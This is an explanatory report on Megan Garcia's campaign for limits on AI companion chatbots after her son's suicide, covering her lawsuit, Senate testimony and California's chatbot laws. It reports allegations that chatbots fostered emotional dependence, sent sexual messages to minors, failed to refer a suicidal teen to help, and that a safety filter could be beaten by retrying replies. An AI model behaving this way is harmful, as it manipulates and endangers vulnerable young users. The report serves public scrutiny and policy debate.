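# Megan Garcia's public advocacy on AI companion chatbots

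## Who Megan Garcia is and what she argues

Megan Garcia is a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, who campaigns for legal limits on AI companion chatbots, especially on children's use of them. Her eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14, after months of conversation with characters on the app Character.AI. She sued the company that October. Since then she has given interviews, testified to state lawmakers and the US Senate, and pressed for bills in California and in Washington. Garcia, then 40, had first spent months unsure whether to speak publicly, according to *Why Grieving Family Went Public with Teen's Addiction to AI Bot*, an interview in People magazine.

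### Companion chatbots and the lawsuit

A companion chatbot is an AI program built to meet a user's social or emotional needs through continuing, human-like conversations. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, lists the typical features of these chatbots in a guide for parents, which Greenfield (2024) summarised for Fortune in *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old's suicide, mom's lawsuit alleges*. Companions remember personal details from earlier chats, play roles such as friend or mentor, imitate empathy, and agree with the user more readily than other AI tools do. Robbie Torney, who works on AI at the group, contrasts them with a bank's service chatbot, which exists to complete a request. The distinction is less clear in practice because people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT.

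On Character.AI, users talk to existing characters, many of them modelled on celebrities or fictional people, or create their own. Large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in huge amounts of writing, produce the replies, which often include descriptions of gestures and facial expressions. The company has marketed the service as "AI that feels alive". Its minimum age is 13, but users report their own age, as a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*. Self-reporting is at best a weak form of age assurance, which covers every method of estimating or verifying a user's age, from analysing behaviour to checking identity documents.

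Garcia filed a 93-page wrongful-death complaint in federal court in Orlando against Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had gone to work. She alleged that the product was defective, that the company knowingly released it without proper safety measures, and that it caused her son's death. Character.AI denied the allegations, and Google said it had played no part in developing the product. Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument and let the case proceed. Courthouse News described this as a ruling that the First Amendment does not protect AI chatbots, but Garcia more carefully told the Senate that the court had rejected the defence "so far". At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks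 only whether they could support a case, so the ruling did not establish what had happened. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

### From warning parents to lobbying lawmakers

Garcia used her first interviews to warn other parents. Duffy's October 2024 CNN report, *This mom believes an AI chatbot is responsible for her son's suicide*, recorded her view that the designers had released an addictive and manipulative product without guardrails or testing, and that children had "no place" on it. On CBS Mornings, she described her son as an honour student and athlete who withdrew from friends and gave up sport as he spent more time online. She also spoke openly about what she had missed. She told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that she had asked her son whom he was talking to and felt relieved when he said it was only an AI bot, which she took for something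 like a game. Roose later played a clip of the interview on the podcast Hard Fork.

By 2025 she was speaking to lawmakers as much as to parents. She often appeared beside California state senator Steve Padilla as he promoted SB 243, his companion chatbot bill. She also testified to legislators in Georgia, where a Republican senator, Ed Setzler, urged her to refuse any settlement so the public would see every detail of the case. That autumn she described herself to NBC News as "just one mother in Florida" up against tech giants, and said she hoped other AI companies would adopt more safety measures for children. In November she told the BBC that a chatbot in the home was like "a predator or a stranger", and that she had foreseen a disaster for many families. She said in the same interview, which The Western Journal relayed, that her son would "without a doubt" be alive had he never used the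 app.

Garcia's core message, that the product is unsafe by design and children should not use it, barely changed in that time, but her view of who should fix it did. In 2024 she mostly wanted parents to know the danger. A year later, in written answers to Senator Cory Booker that her lawyers signed, Garcia (2025) objected to making parents responsible for the problem. She wrote that nobody expects drivers to design an emergency brake, and that parental controls come too late because they don't change the product's design, though she granted that they might be better than nothing. She had also begun to criticize the industry rather than a single company. In April 2026, Axios reported in *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) that she had joined other parents in writing to Senate committee leaders.

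### The case she put to the Senate

Garcia made her fullest public argument on 16 September 2025, in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Her argument starts with how chatbots are designed. She said companies give them human mannerisms, build them to mirror and validate a child's emotions, and add a memory that captures a psychological profile of the child, who then grows attached. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether imitating human relationships made the products more addictive for children who struggle to tell fantasy from reality, Garcia agreed.

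Garcia argues that users' emotional attachment to chatbots is worth money to AI companies. She cited reporting that Character.AI's users spend an average of more than two hours a day with its chatbots, and told the senators that AI companies and their investors had long understood that "capturing our children's emotional dependence means market dominance". As evidence of the founders' attitude, she mentioned a podcast joke about replacing "your mom" rather than Google, and Shazeer's public remark that he wanted to build the thing and launch it as fast as he could.

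Third, she testified that the platform had no means of protecting her son or notifying an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts, and that the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he needed to talk to someone who was. She argued that Character.AI and Google had the technology and research to do better but chose speed. In her answers to Booker, she wrote that developers already use tools to detect prompts that break their content rules or might expose them to copyright claims. They could do the same for conversations about self-harm, she wrote, and the main reason they had not was that they saw no legal risk in not doing so.

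She then asked Congress to act as it had when the makers of tobacco, cars without seat belts and unsafe toys put profit before safety. Tobacco is the weakest of these comparisons, because researchers had tied smoking to disease across large populations before Congress restricted cigarettes, and nobody has data of that kind on chatbots. Seat belts and toys fit her argument better because the aim in both cases is to build in protection against a harm that the maker can foresee.

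Senator Katie Britt asked each witness what they most wanted from the companies or from Congress. Garcia wanted a rule to stop companies from releasing products before testing them properly and making them suitable for children. She also wanted Congress to make companies publish their research, because "they know what these companies are doing, we don't", and to require age verification strict enough that nobody under 18 could use a chatbot. She made this last request about "chatbots" in general, not just companions, though she tied it to the technology "in its current form".

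In her written answers, Garcia was less strict on this last point. She proposed age verification or age assurance, together with verifiable parental consent, for products that no independent body had found safe for children, which would leave some minors with access. She was stricter on other points, calling for recalls of defective products already on the market and saying that when a user is in crisis, the developer should bring in rescue services and tell any parent whose account is linked to the child's.

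She also backed a ban on forced arbitration, in which terms of service send disputes to a private process instead of a court. Such a ban lets families take claims they already have to court. A private right of action goes further by letting an injured person sue under a law, instead of leaving enforcement to officials. Much of the later argument over state and federal bills is about whether they include one.

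Another dispute concerns preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Some senators had proposed barring states from regulating AI, and Klobuchar asked whether any witness thought this was a good idea. Garcia answered, "I don't," and no witness disagreed. There was no federal law on companion chatbots, so preemption would have removed the state rules Garcia was helping to write and left nothing in their place.

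Some of Garcia's work does not depend on legislation. She told Senator Dick Durbin that she speaks to every paediatrician and therapist she runs into so that they can start screening for chatbot use. She said doctors know as little about these apps as parents do.

### How well the argument holds up

The subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, said he had invited company representatives but none had come, so nobody at the hearing disputed Garcia's account or offered a different interpretation of the evidence. Her account can be partly checked against public sources.

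Garcia's description of the product is the best-supported part of her argument. Character.AI's marketing and CNN's description of the chatbots' replies both show the human-like style. The company's statements also support her complaint about missing safeguards. It told CNN in October 2024 that it had within the previous six months added a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line, which places the change after February. In December 2024 it announced its first parental controls, for release the following year. The company's account differs from Garcia's in saying that every chat already carried a disclaimer that the characters were not real. Both can be true, because her complaint was about what the chatbot itself wrote to her son.

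Garcia told senators that the company had marketed the app as safe for children 12 and over, and another mother at the hearing remembered the same rating from 2023. By October 2024, when CNN checked, Apple's store listed the app as 17+.

Motive is much harder to establish. The claim that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing" is an allegation. A founder's joke and a wish to launch quickly are consistent with recklessness, but they do not show that anyone set out to make children dependent. When Klobuchar asked why companies' chatbots send sexual messages to minors, Garcia said "I believe it's for engagement", presenting this as her inference. Character.AI had given a different explanation in December 2024, saying that users often prompt the chatbots to get such replies. Even if that is right, it does not explain why the product would produce them for a 14-year-old. Garcia's statement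 that the same thing is happening to children "in every State" rests on conversations with other parents, which cannot show how often it happens.

No court has ruled on Garcia's claim that the app caused her son's death, because the case was settled. Campaigners often cite surveys, but surveys cannot establish whether the claim is true. Common Sense Media questioned 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025. It found that 72% had used an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 21% a few times a week, as the Sacramento Bee reported in Government Technology's *California Lawmakers Worry AI Chatbots Harming Teens*. A third had social reasons for using them, such as practising conversation, flirting or seeking support for their mental health. The group supported SB 243, so it had a stake in the subject. At the hearing, Torney said three in four teenagers were "already using" companions,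 which suggests regular use, but the 72% figure counts anyone who had used one even once.

Figures like these count users but don't measure the effects of use. If 72% of teenagers have tried a companion, then roughly 72% of teenagers who die by suicide will have tried one even if the apps have no effect. Some research also links companion use with loneliness, but that is weak evidence too, because lonely teenagers may seek out chatbots, or depression may lead to both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Common Sense Media itself names teenagers with depression, anxiety or few social ties as the ones most at risk from companions, and these teenagers already have a higher risk of suicide. A study of loneliness also doesn't measure suicide. None of this refutes Garcia, because a product can contribute to a particular death without visibly changing national statistics. The evidence for that would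 be in the records of the individual case.

The strongest expert support for her at the hearing came from Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein (2025) explained that the brain regions behind the craving for social reward mature early in puberty, while those that control impulses are not fully mature until the mid-twenties. A chatbot that always agrees and is always available appeals to that craving before a teenager can fully control it. It also takes up time a teenager would otherwise spend practising how to deal with other people, including the small quarrels that teach compromise. Decades of research on adolescence support this mechanism, which is a plausible explanation of how human-like design would lead to attachment, the first half of Garcia's argument.

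Prinstein acknowledged that the direct evidence on chatbots is more limited. He wrote that some research with adults suggests companions relieve loneliness in the short term, while other studies that followed people over time suggest they deepen it. He cited an unpublished manuscript for the link between companionship use and loneliness in adolescents. Its title refers to young adults, though he counts adolescence as lasting until about 25. He had seen no epidemiological data on how many people use chatbots as therapists.

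He nonetheless thought Congress should act without waiting for long-term studies, and he asked for several of the things Garcia wanted, including independent testing before release. He recommended protective default settings, clear and persistent disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, and AI literacy lessons at school, but he did not ask for a ban on under-18s. Torney, by contrast, told Britt that minors should have no AI companions. One of the two expert witnesses therefore supported Garcia's most drastic request, though it appeared to go further than Torney's position because she had asked for a bar on chatbots in general.

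When Britt asked about long-term effects, Prinstein told her, "We need desperately more research." In writing, he called for sustained federal funding of independent studies that follow young people over years, run by scientists who have no conflicts of interest and have access to the companies' data. Garcia demands that companies publish their research for the same reason, since the firms she wants Congress to regulate hold the records that could show how heavy use affects a vulnerable teenager.

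## California's companion chatbot law: what she backed and what passed

Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued Character.AI. In his written argument for the bill, he said the death of a Florida teenager had made the dangers of companion chatbots for children evident. His first draft had no suicide protocol and gave injured users no right to sue. He added both in March, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). In the same amendments, he dropped a requirement that operators report how many minors attempted or died by suicide after the operator had detected suicidal thoughts. Operators would have struggled to collect those figures, since they seldom learn what happens to a user, but nothing else in the bill would have produced data on outcomes.

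### Garcia's testimony

Garcia testified at three California hearings in 2025, speaking for herself rather than for an organisation. CalMatters' *Megan Garcia* lists two hearings on SB 243 (8 April and 8 July) and one on AB 1064 (29 April), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots.

At a news conference before the April hearing, Garcia said she was grateful that California was laying the groundwork with SB 243, but that the state would eventually need "a comprehensive regulatory framework to address all the harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers tackle potential dangers of AI chatbots*. A Character.AI spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company welcomed working with lawmakers. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill that day, 12 to 0.

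Her July testimony to the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee was more personal. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the bill, quotes it at length in *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025). Garcia made much the same complaints she would take to the US Senate in September, about the lack of crisis help, a chatbot that never said it was an AI, and design that encourages heavier use. She said that if a law like SB 243, with its suicide protocols, had been in force, her son "might still be alive today". This claim was more careful than the one she made to the BBC in November about the app itself. She added that the goal was "not to stifle innovation". The committee passed the bill 11–1.

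At that stage, the bill had a provision matching each of her complaints. It required crisis referrals, regular notices that the chatbot was not human, and steps to stop chatbots from encouraging heavier use.

Senator Steve Padilla has credited Garcia mainly with making the case for SB 243. In a letter to every California legislator on 27 August, Padilla's office (2025) called her a "fierce advocate for chatbot safeguards" who had travelled to statehouses and think tanks around the world, and Padilla wrote that he had been honoured to have her beside him twice that year. Most of the letter was about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 and whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. Padilla concluded from his case that the bill had to keep covering general-purpose chatbots, because people regularly use them as companions.

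### From the July bill to the statute

The Assembly amended the bill on 4 September, eight weeks after Garcia appeared in support of it for the second time. Legislative staff wrote that the changes "significantly narrow" the bill's requirements. The table compares the version described in the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) with the enacted text.

| Provision | Bill in July 2025 | Enacted law |
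|---|---|---|
| Engagement rewards | Reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use | None |
| AI disclosure | To every user, at the start of each interaction | To anyone who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human, and to every known minor |
| Reminders | To every user every three hours, that the chatbot is not human | To known minors only, every three hours, with advice to take a break |
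| Suicide protocol | A published protocol for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, with crisis referrals | A published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, with crisis referrals |
| Sexual content | None | For known minors, reasonable measures against explicit images and against directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct |
| Third-party audits | Regular and independent, with a public summary | None |
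| Annual report to the state | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject | From July 2027, the number of crisis referrals and a description of protocols |
| Private right of action | Court orders, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The same |

The only clear addition is the rule on sexual content, which covers only sexual images and direct urging to engage in sexual conduct. Sexual role-play in text therefore seems to fall outside it, although Garcia's complaint was about written conversations. The child-specific rules also apply only to users the operator knows are minors. On an app where users report their own age, a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 isn't covered by those rules unless the company learns their real age some other way.

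Under the July bill, companies would have had to report each year how often their chatbots brought up suicide unprompted, which is close to what Garcia and other parents allege. The law that passed instead requires a count of crisis referrals, which measures how often a safeguard operated but not how often it failed.

The bill passed with its private right of action intact. Judiciary Committee staff explained that a plaintiff must show "injury in fact", meaning concrete harm. A user could not sue just because a notice did not appear, but might have a claim if a chatbot did not make a required crisis referral and the user then had a mental health crisis.

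### The September split

The bill lost many of its best-known supporters because of the amendments. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their backing in the days before the final votes, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Tech Oversight, a group critical of the large technology companies, objected to the loss of audits, the delay in reporting, and new exemptions for video games and smart speakers. It also said companies could easily ignore the "actual knowledge" test for a user's age. The paediatricians feared that parents would believe their children were protected when they were not. They wrote that without audits the bill risked becoming "an empty gesture". Both groups warned that other states might copy the bill.

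Padilla replied that he too would want the strongest possible protections, but that a legislature must pass a bill and a governor must sign it "in order to have any protections at all". Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the amendments, and Padilla confirmed that he was working closely with it. The Assembly passed the bill 59–1 on 10 September, and the Senate agreed to the amended version 33–3 the next day. The stronger version had also had enough votes in the Senate, which passed it 28–5 in June. Newsom's signature was less certain, and his veto of the other chatbot bill a month later suggests that Padilla had reason to worry.

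Lawmakers also had a legal reason to drop the limit on engagement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that such a blanket restriction would face strict scrutiny, the toughest constitutional test for laws that restrict speech. Courts had already blocked two California laws on children's use of online services. But lawmakers kept the suicide protocol, even though the foundation made the same objection to it.

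Industry groups had opposed SB 243 from the start, chiefly over its definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta and OpenAI, asked whether a chatbot that runs a mock job interview meets a social need, and whether remembering earlier questions amounts to a relationship. Those are fair questions about vague wording. The Computer & Communications Industry Association made a weaker case. In its July statement, CCIA (2025) warned that the bill would cover customer service tools and require age verification, but the text already excluded bots used only for customer service and contained no age verification rule. CCIA also said companies would face private lawsuits over trivial lapses, which the injury requirement makes unlikely. Both groups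 wanted the Attorney General, rather than private plaintiffs, to enforce the law.

After the amendments, CCIA described SB 243 as "more of a reasonable and tailored approach" than AB 1064, and the Chamber of Progress, which Google, Apple and Amazon help to fund, called the amended bill workable. TechNet still had concerns, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and investors, asked Newsom to veto both bills. The industry had won much lighter duties for the companies covered, but not the argument over scope. The amendments added exemptions for uses such as productivity and internal research but left the core definition unchanged.

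The Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying the California legislature in the first half of 2025, compared with about $94,000 for Common Sense. Those totals cover many bills, so they don't show how much each group spent on these two.

### What Garcia said the law would do

Garcia did not join the groups that had left. When Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October, she thanked Senator Steve Padilla and his co-authors for acting quickly. In *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office, she said companion chatbots in California would now be unable to discuss suicide with "a child or vulnerable individual" or help anyone plan a suicide.

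The statute bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services, and publish the details. It requires operators to run this system but doesn't guarantee that the system will work every time. Padilla's own August letter gave an example of how safeguards can fail, quoting OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT already directed people to crisis helplines but that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Garcia worries most about those conversations.

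She was more accurate when she said in the same statement that there was finally a law requiring companies to protect users who express suicidal thoughts. That duty covers both adults and children, whether or not the company knows their age. New York had enacted a similar requirement in May, so California's was not quite the first, despite the release's title. There is little evidence yet of how well California's requirement works, since the state's first annual reports are not due until after July 2027.

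### AB 1064 and the veto

AB 1064, the LEAD for Kids Act, was closer to what Garcia had asked of the US Senate in September. As introduced, it would have created a state board to sort AI products for children by risk. The simpler final version barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or violence, or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges.

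AB 1064's test depends on what a product could foreseeably do, whereas SB 243 concerns the precautions a company has taken. If a company's filters stop nearly all conversations encouraging self-harm, but its own testing shows that a persistent user can still get past them, the company might well satisfy SB 243. Under AB 1064, it could not offer the chatbot to children, because the failure is foreseeable. That puts the burden on the company before release, as Garcia wanted. The standard is also very hard for a large language model to meet, because nobody can list all its possible replies in advance.

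Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" and supported its goal, but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. He argued that adolescents had to learn to use AI safely and could not do so if the state kept it from them. Bauer-Kahan answered that the bill would still have allowed educational tools, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*. Newsom's reading of the bill's test still seems right for companion chatbots, which her answer did not address. Garcia had asked that no one under 18 have access to chatbots in their current form, so the prospect of a ban would hardly have been a reason for her to oppose the bill.

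Garcia commented only on SB 243 in Padilla's release, saying it was encouraging to have leaders who were "not influenced by big tech". Common Sense Media had been on the same side as Garcia in the spring and had sponsored AB 1064. Its statement *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed that bill's veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by the industry.

### Adam's Law

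In his veto message, Newsom had promised to develop a children's bill in 2026 that built on SB 243. Padilla acted first with SB 300, which would have replaced SB 243's requirement that operators take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from known minors with a requirement to prevent any sexually explicit material from reaching them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) records the objection from TechNet and its allies that nobody had yet seen how the original law worked. SB 243 had been in force for less than two weeks when the hearing took place on 13 January.

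The larger changes began with a ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed early in the year. They paused it after other child safety groups criticised its content and the decision to bypass the legislature. Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks used its framework for two matching bills, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). Padilla's bill, SB 1119, became Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. It passed 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

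Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much stricter ones. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, so not knowing who is a minor no longer exempts a company from its duties. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the Attorney General's rules to treat self-declared age as insufficient. Companies that admit children must assess risks before releasing a new chatbot and submit to independent audits. If they find a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, they must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027.

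The law also revives parts of both 2025 bills. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates children from family and friends, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Notifications are off by default, and only a parent can change that setting or the time limits. Families can sue over harmful outputs and over failures in crisis referral, parental notice and default settings, but not over every breach of the law.

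Much of the law matches what Garcia had asked Congress for a year earlier, including safety checks before release, age assurance and warnings to parents. It does not bar minors from companion chatbots, but it gives companies a reason to do so, because an operator that identifies and excludes minors avoids nearly all the new duties. It is hard to say how much of the law is due to Garcia. It bears another child's name, and when it passed the legislature, Padilla's office quoted Raine's parents, not Garcia. But her testimony helped establish SB 243, and Padilla's prediction that SB 243 would become "the bedrock for further regulation" came true in California within a year.

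### Copies in other states

The paediatricians' warning about precedent has proved at least partly right in other states. In 2026, lawmakers in states including Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington introduced chatbot bills largely modelled on SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that technology companies had contributed heavily to many of the state bills, and that some of those already enacted exempt most of the most popular chatbots.

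Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* explained in March how such exemptions work. Bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled Oregon's new law, but all except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. That wording could excuse Meta and Google, which add chatbots to products people already use. The bills also restricted lawsuits, and the strictest let only the state attorney general enforce them. SB 243 has no such exemption for embedded chatbots and lets injured users sue, so these weaknesses came from later drafting rather than from the law Garcia backed.

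Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Tech Oversight's Marjorie Connolly described a familiar method in which lobbyists supply whole bills and then use other groups to make it look as if the bills have local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had seen no model bill and that Google had simply been consistent about what it wanted. The similar wording in six states makes some coordination likely but does not show who wrote the text.

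Colorado departed from the weaker pattern. Cynthia Montoya's 13-year-old daughter had used Character.AI before dying by suicide, and her family also settled with the company. Montoya approached Colorado lawmakers about protecting minors. The state's 2026 chatbot law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, which SB 243 never did.

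## Her replies to Character.AI's safety changes

Character.AI changed its product for teenagers several times between Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024 and its settlement in January 2026. Her public responses hardly varied. She said the company was acting late and on its own terms, and she wanted proof that the changes worked.

### The first changes, October and December 2024

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced better detection of conversations that broke its guidelines, a revised disclaimer reminding users that they were talking to a bot, and a notice after an hour on the platform. It also adjusted its model for under-18s to make "sensitive or suggestive content" less likely. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reproduced a public post in which the company offered the family its condolences and said it took users' safety very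 seriously.

Garcia told CNN's Duffy that the changes were "too little, too late" and that she wished children weren't allowed on the app at all. Her complaint had asked for a warning to minors and their parents that the product was unsuitable for minors. The new disclaimer fell well short of that because it told users that characters were not real without saying whether minors should use the app, and parents might never see it. The company kept its minimum age at 13 and did not address her main objection for another year.

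In December 2024, days after two Texas families filed their own suit, the company introduced a separate model for teenagers. It had built the model in about a month to steer conversations away from romantic or suggestive replies, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* and Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*. The company also promised parental controls and said that teenagers would "eventually" be unable to dismiss the hourly notice. Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive, told Axios that models for entertainment should be "fun to talk to" and that he wanted the platform to be "engaging and safe". Garcia sees these goals as conflicting because she blames the engaging features for children's dependence.

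Garcia criticised the company's filter in her written answers to Senator Booker in October 2025. She wrote that when the filter catches a reply, the user sees a notice that it may violate the company's terms, but a child can keep hitting return until a reply gets through. She called this "a measure designed to look like intervention". Her evidence was other families' court complaints, so this remains an allegation, but the weakness she describes is plausible because a language model can write a different reply each time. If a filter caught 95% of harmful replies and a child made the chatbot try 20 times, the chance that at least one harmful reply got through would be about 64%, assuming every attempt was harmful and the filter's errors were independent. A filter that catches most harmful replies can therefore still fail when a user keeps trying, unless the company ends the conversation.

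The teen model also applied only to users who had given their real age. Parental Insights, the set of parental controls the company released in 2025, depended on parents knowing about the app, and all the parents in the first two lawsuits said they had not known their children used it. In her September 2025 Senate testimony, Garcia asked Congress to ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot output to children outright, although the company had by then been trying to prevent it for nine months.

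### Chatbots imitating her son

On 19 March 2025, Garcia discovered that Character.AI was hosting a chatbot based on her son. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune, in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*, that Garcia's lawyers found several more through a simple search on the app. The chatbots used his name and picture. The lawyers said the chatbots tried to imitate his personality and that one offered calls in his voice.

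Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, said the team was "horrified". Character.AI replied that the characters broke its terms of service and that it had removed them. It added that users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day, and that it keeps extending a blocklist meant to block characters like these.

Character.AI had good reason to put Garcia's son on a blocklist, even though nobody could list every dead teenager in advance. The company had publicly mourned him five months earlier, and his name had been in the news ever since. It had also had a warning in 2024, when the BBC found chatbots on the platform imitating two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Removing the characters Garcia's team had found did not fix the wider problem. In October 2025, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had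 logged more than 3,000 conversations. The company later removed it too.

### Her son's last messages

Garcia told the Senate in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to read everything her son wrote in his final minutes. Her complaint already included messages found on his phone. Through the lawsuit she learned of others, which her lawyers had read and referred to in court filings. She said Character.AI was withholding them from her as confidential "trade secrets".

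In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) argued that a company should never be able to tell parents that it owns what their child wrote before dying. She asked Congress to guarantee that companies could not use trade secrecy to keep parents from their children's data. In her answers to Booker, she also objected to terms of service that label users' chat logs "proprietary data". She said companies impose these terms without giving people a real chance to assert their privacy rights.

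The company's statements after the hearing did not address the point. It told the Associated Press that its "hearts go out to the families" (O'Brien, 2025, *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach,' parents testify*). A spokesperson expressed similar condolences to the families in a statement to NPR for *Their teenage sons died by suicide. Now they are sounding an alarm*, and listed safety features, including disclaimers that users should treat everything a character says as fiction.

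Companies in litigation often mark sensitive documents so that the other side's lawyers can read them but their client cannot, so the arrangement Garcia described is not unusual in itself. A competitor might conceivably learn something about how the product works from logs of a chatbot's replies. But Garcia was asking to read the messages her son typed, and it is much harder to see what commercial secret those could contain.

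### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit minors to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that teenagers could keep their accounts and make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The company also promised to fund an independent non-profit called the AI Safety Lab.

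The company said it had seen news reports and received questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This was a change of position, because its earlier measures had tried to clean up what the chatbots said or to remind users what they were, whereas Garcia had argued that the relationship itself was harmful. The company did not say she was right, and Harrison Dupré noted in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that it cited no internal safety research and did not mention the lawsuits. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, called the decision "a very bold step". In August he had told Wired that his six-year-old daughter loved the app, whose minimum age was 13, and that its disclaimers were clear enough to keep users from mistaking a character for a real companion.

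Garcia gave her main reply to NBC News the next day. She said the change had come "about three years too late", in remarks relayed by IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*. The app had launched publicly in 2022, roughly three years earlier. Garcia doubted that the company had acted simply out of good citizenship, because a company with that motive "would not have released chatbots to children in the first place". Earlier in October, she had written to Booker that developers deserve no reward for volunteering to do what they should have done all along.

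Her lawyers were warmer, though they disagreed with each other. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, said that he and Garcia were "encouraged". He told Bloomberg Government, in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), that this was "the only time in 30 years of litigation" he had seen a company take responsibility in this way. Jain, who runs the Tech Justice Law Project, called the change a "good first step" but said the company had not changed the design features that make users dependent, which also affect adults. The age limit does not address that objection, because an 18-year-old gets the same product as before.

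Bergman's firm and the children's advocacy group Fairplay both credited Garcia and other parents for the change. In its *Statement on Character.AI's Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots*, Fairplay also called for laws to hold every AI company to the same standard, because companies such as Instagram had usually broken promises made under pressure. By contrast, Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, saw the decision as a company setting its own limits, as the First Amendment encourages, and compared it to film and video-game ratings. But she also expected other companies to follow because of government probes and the public outcry over the lawsuits, so even by her account the restraint was only partly voluntary.

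### Age checks and children's data

Garcia's most specific objection was about enforcement. In a statement to Bloomberg Government, she called Character.AI's age verification plan "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved". She told NBC News she needed proof that the company could tell how old its users were.

Garcia had asked whether the company's age checks work, and the company gave a partial answer that described only the procedure. It would use an in-house tool that estimates age from a user's chats and connected accounts, alongside outside software. If those left any doubt that a user was an adult, the user would have to pass a full check by Persona, an identity verification company, to get the adult version. Whether this works depends on how many minors the first stage wrongly passes as adults, since those minors never reach Persona.

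After the October announcement, the CBS programme 60 Minutes found that a user could enter any age and reach the adult version without an identity document or parental permission. This supports Garcia's doubts about sign-up but doesn't show how well the whole system works, because the tool is supposed to estimate users' ages from their behaviour after they join, and a journalist testing the site is presumably an adult whom it should let through. A proper test would follow accounts that minors had opened under false ages, with their parents' consent, and measure how many the company caught and how quickly.

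Garcia also wanted the company to be more open about the information it collects from young people. A spokesperson replied that the company does not sell users' voice or text data. That does not address her earlier complaint to the Senate that the company trained its products on children's most private thoughts. Its privacy policy allows it to use personal data to improve its models, target advertising and recruit new users.

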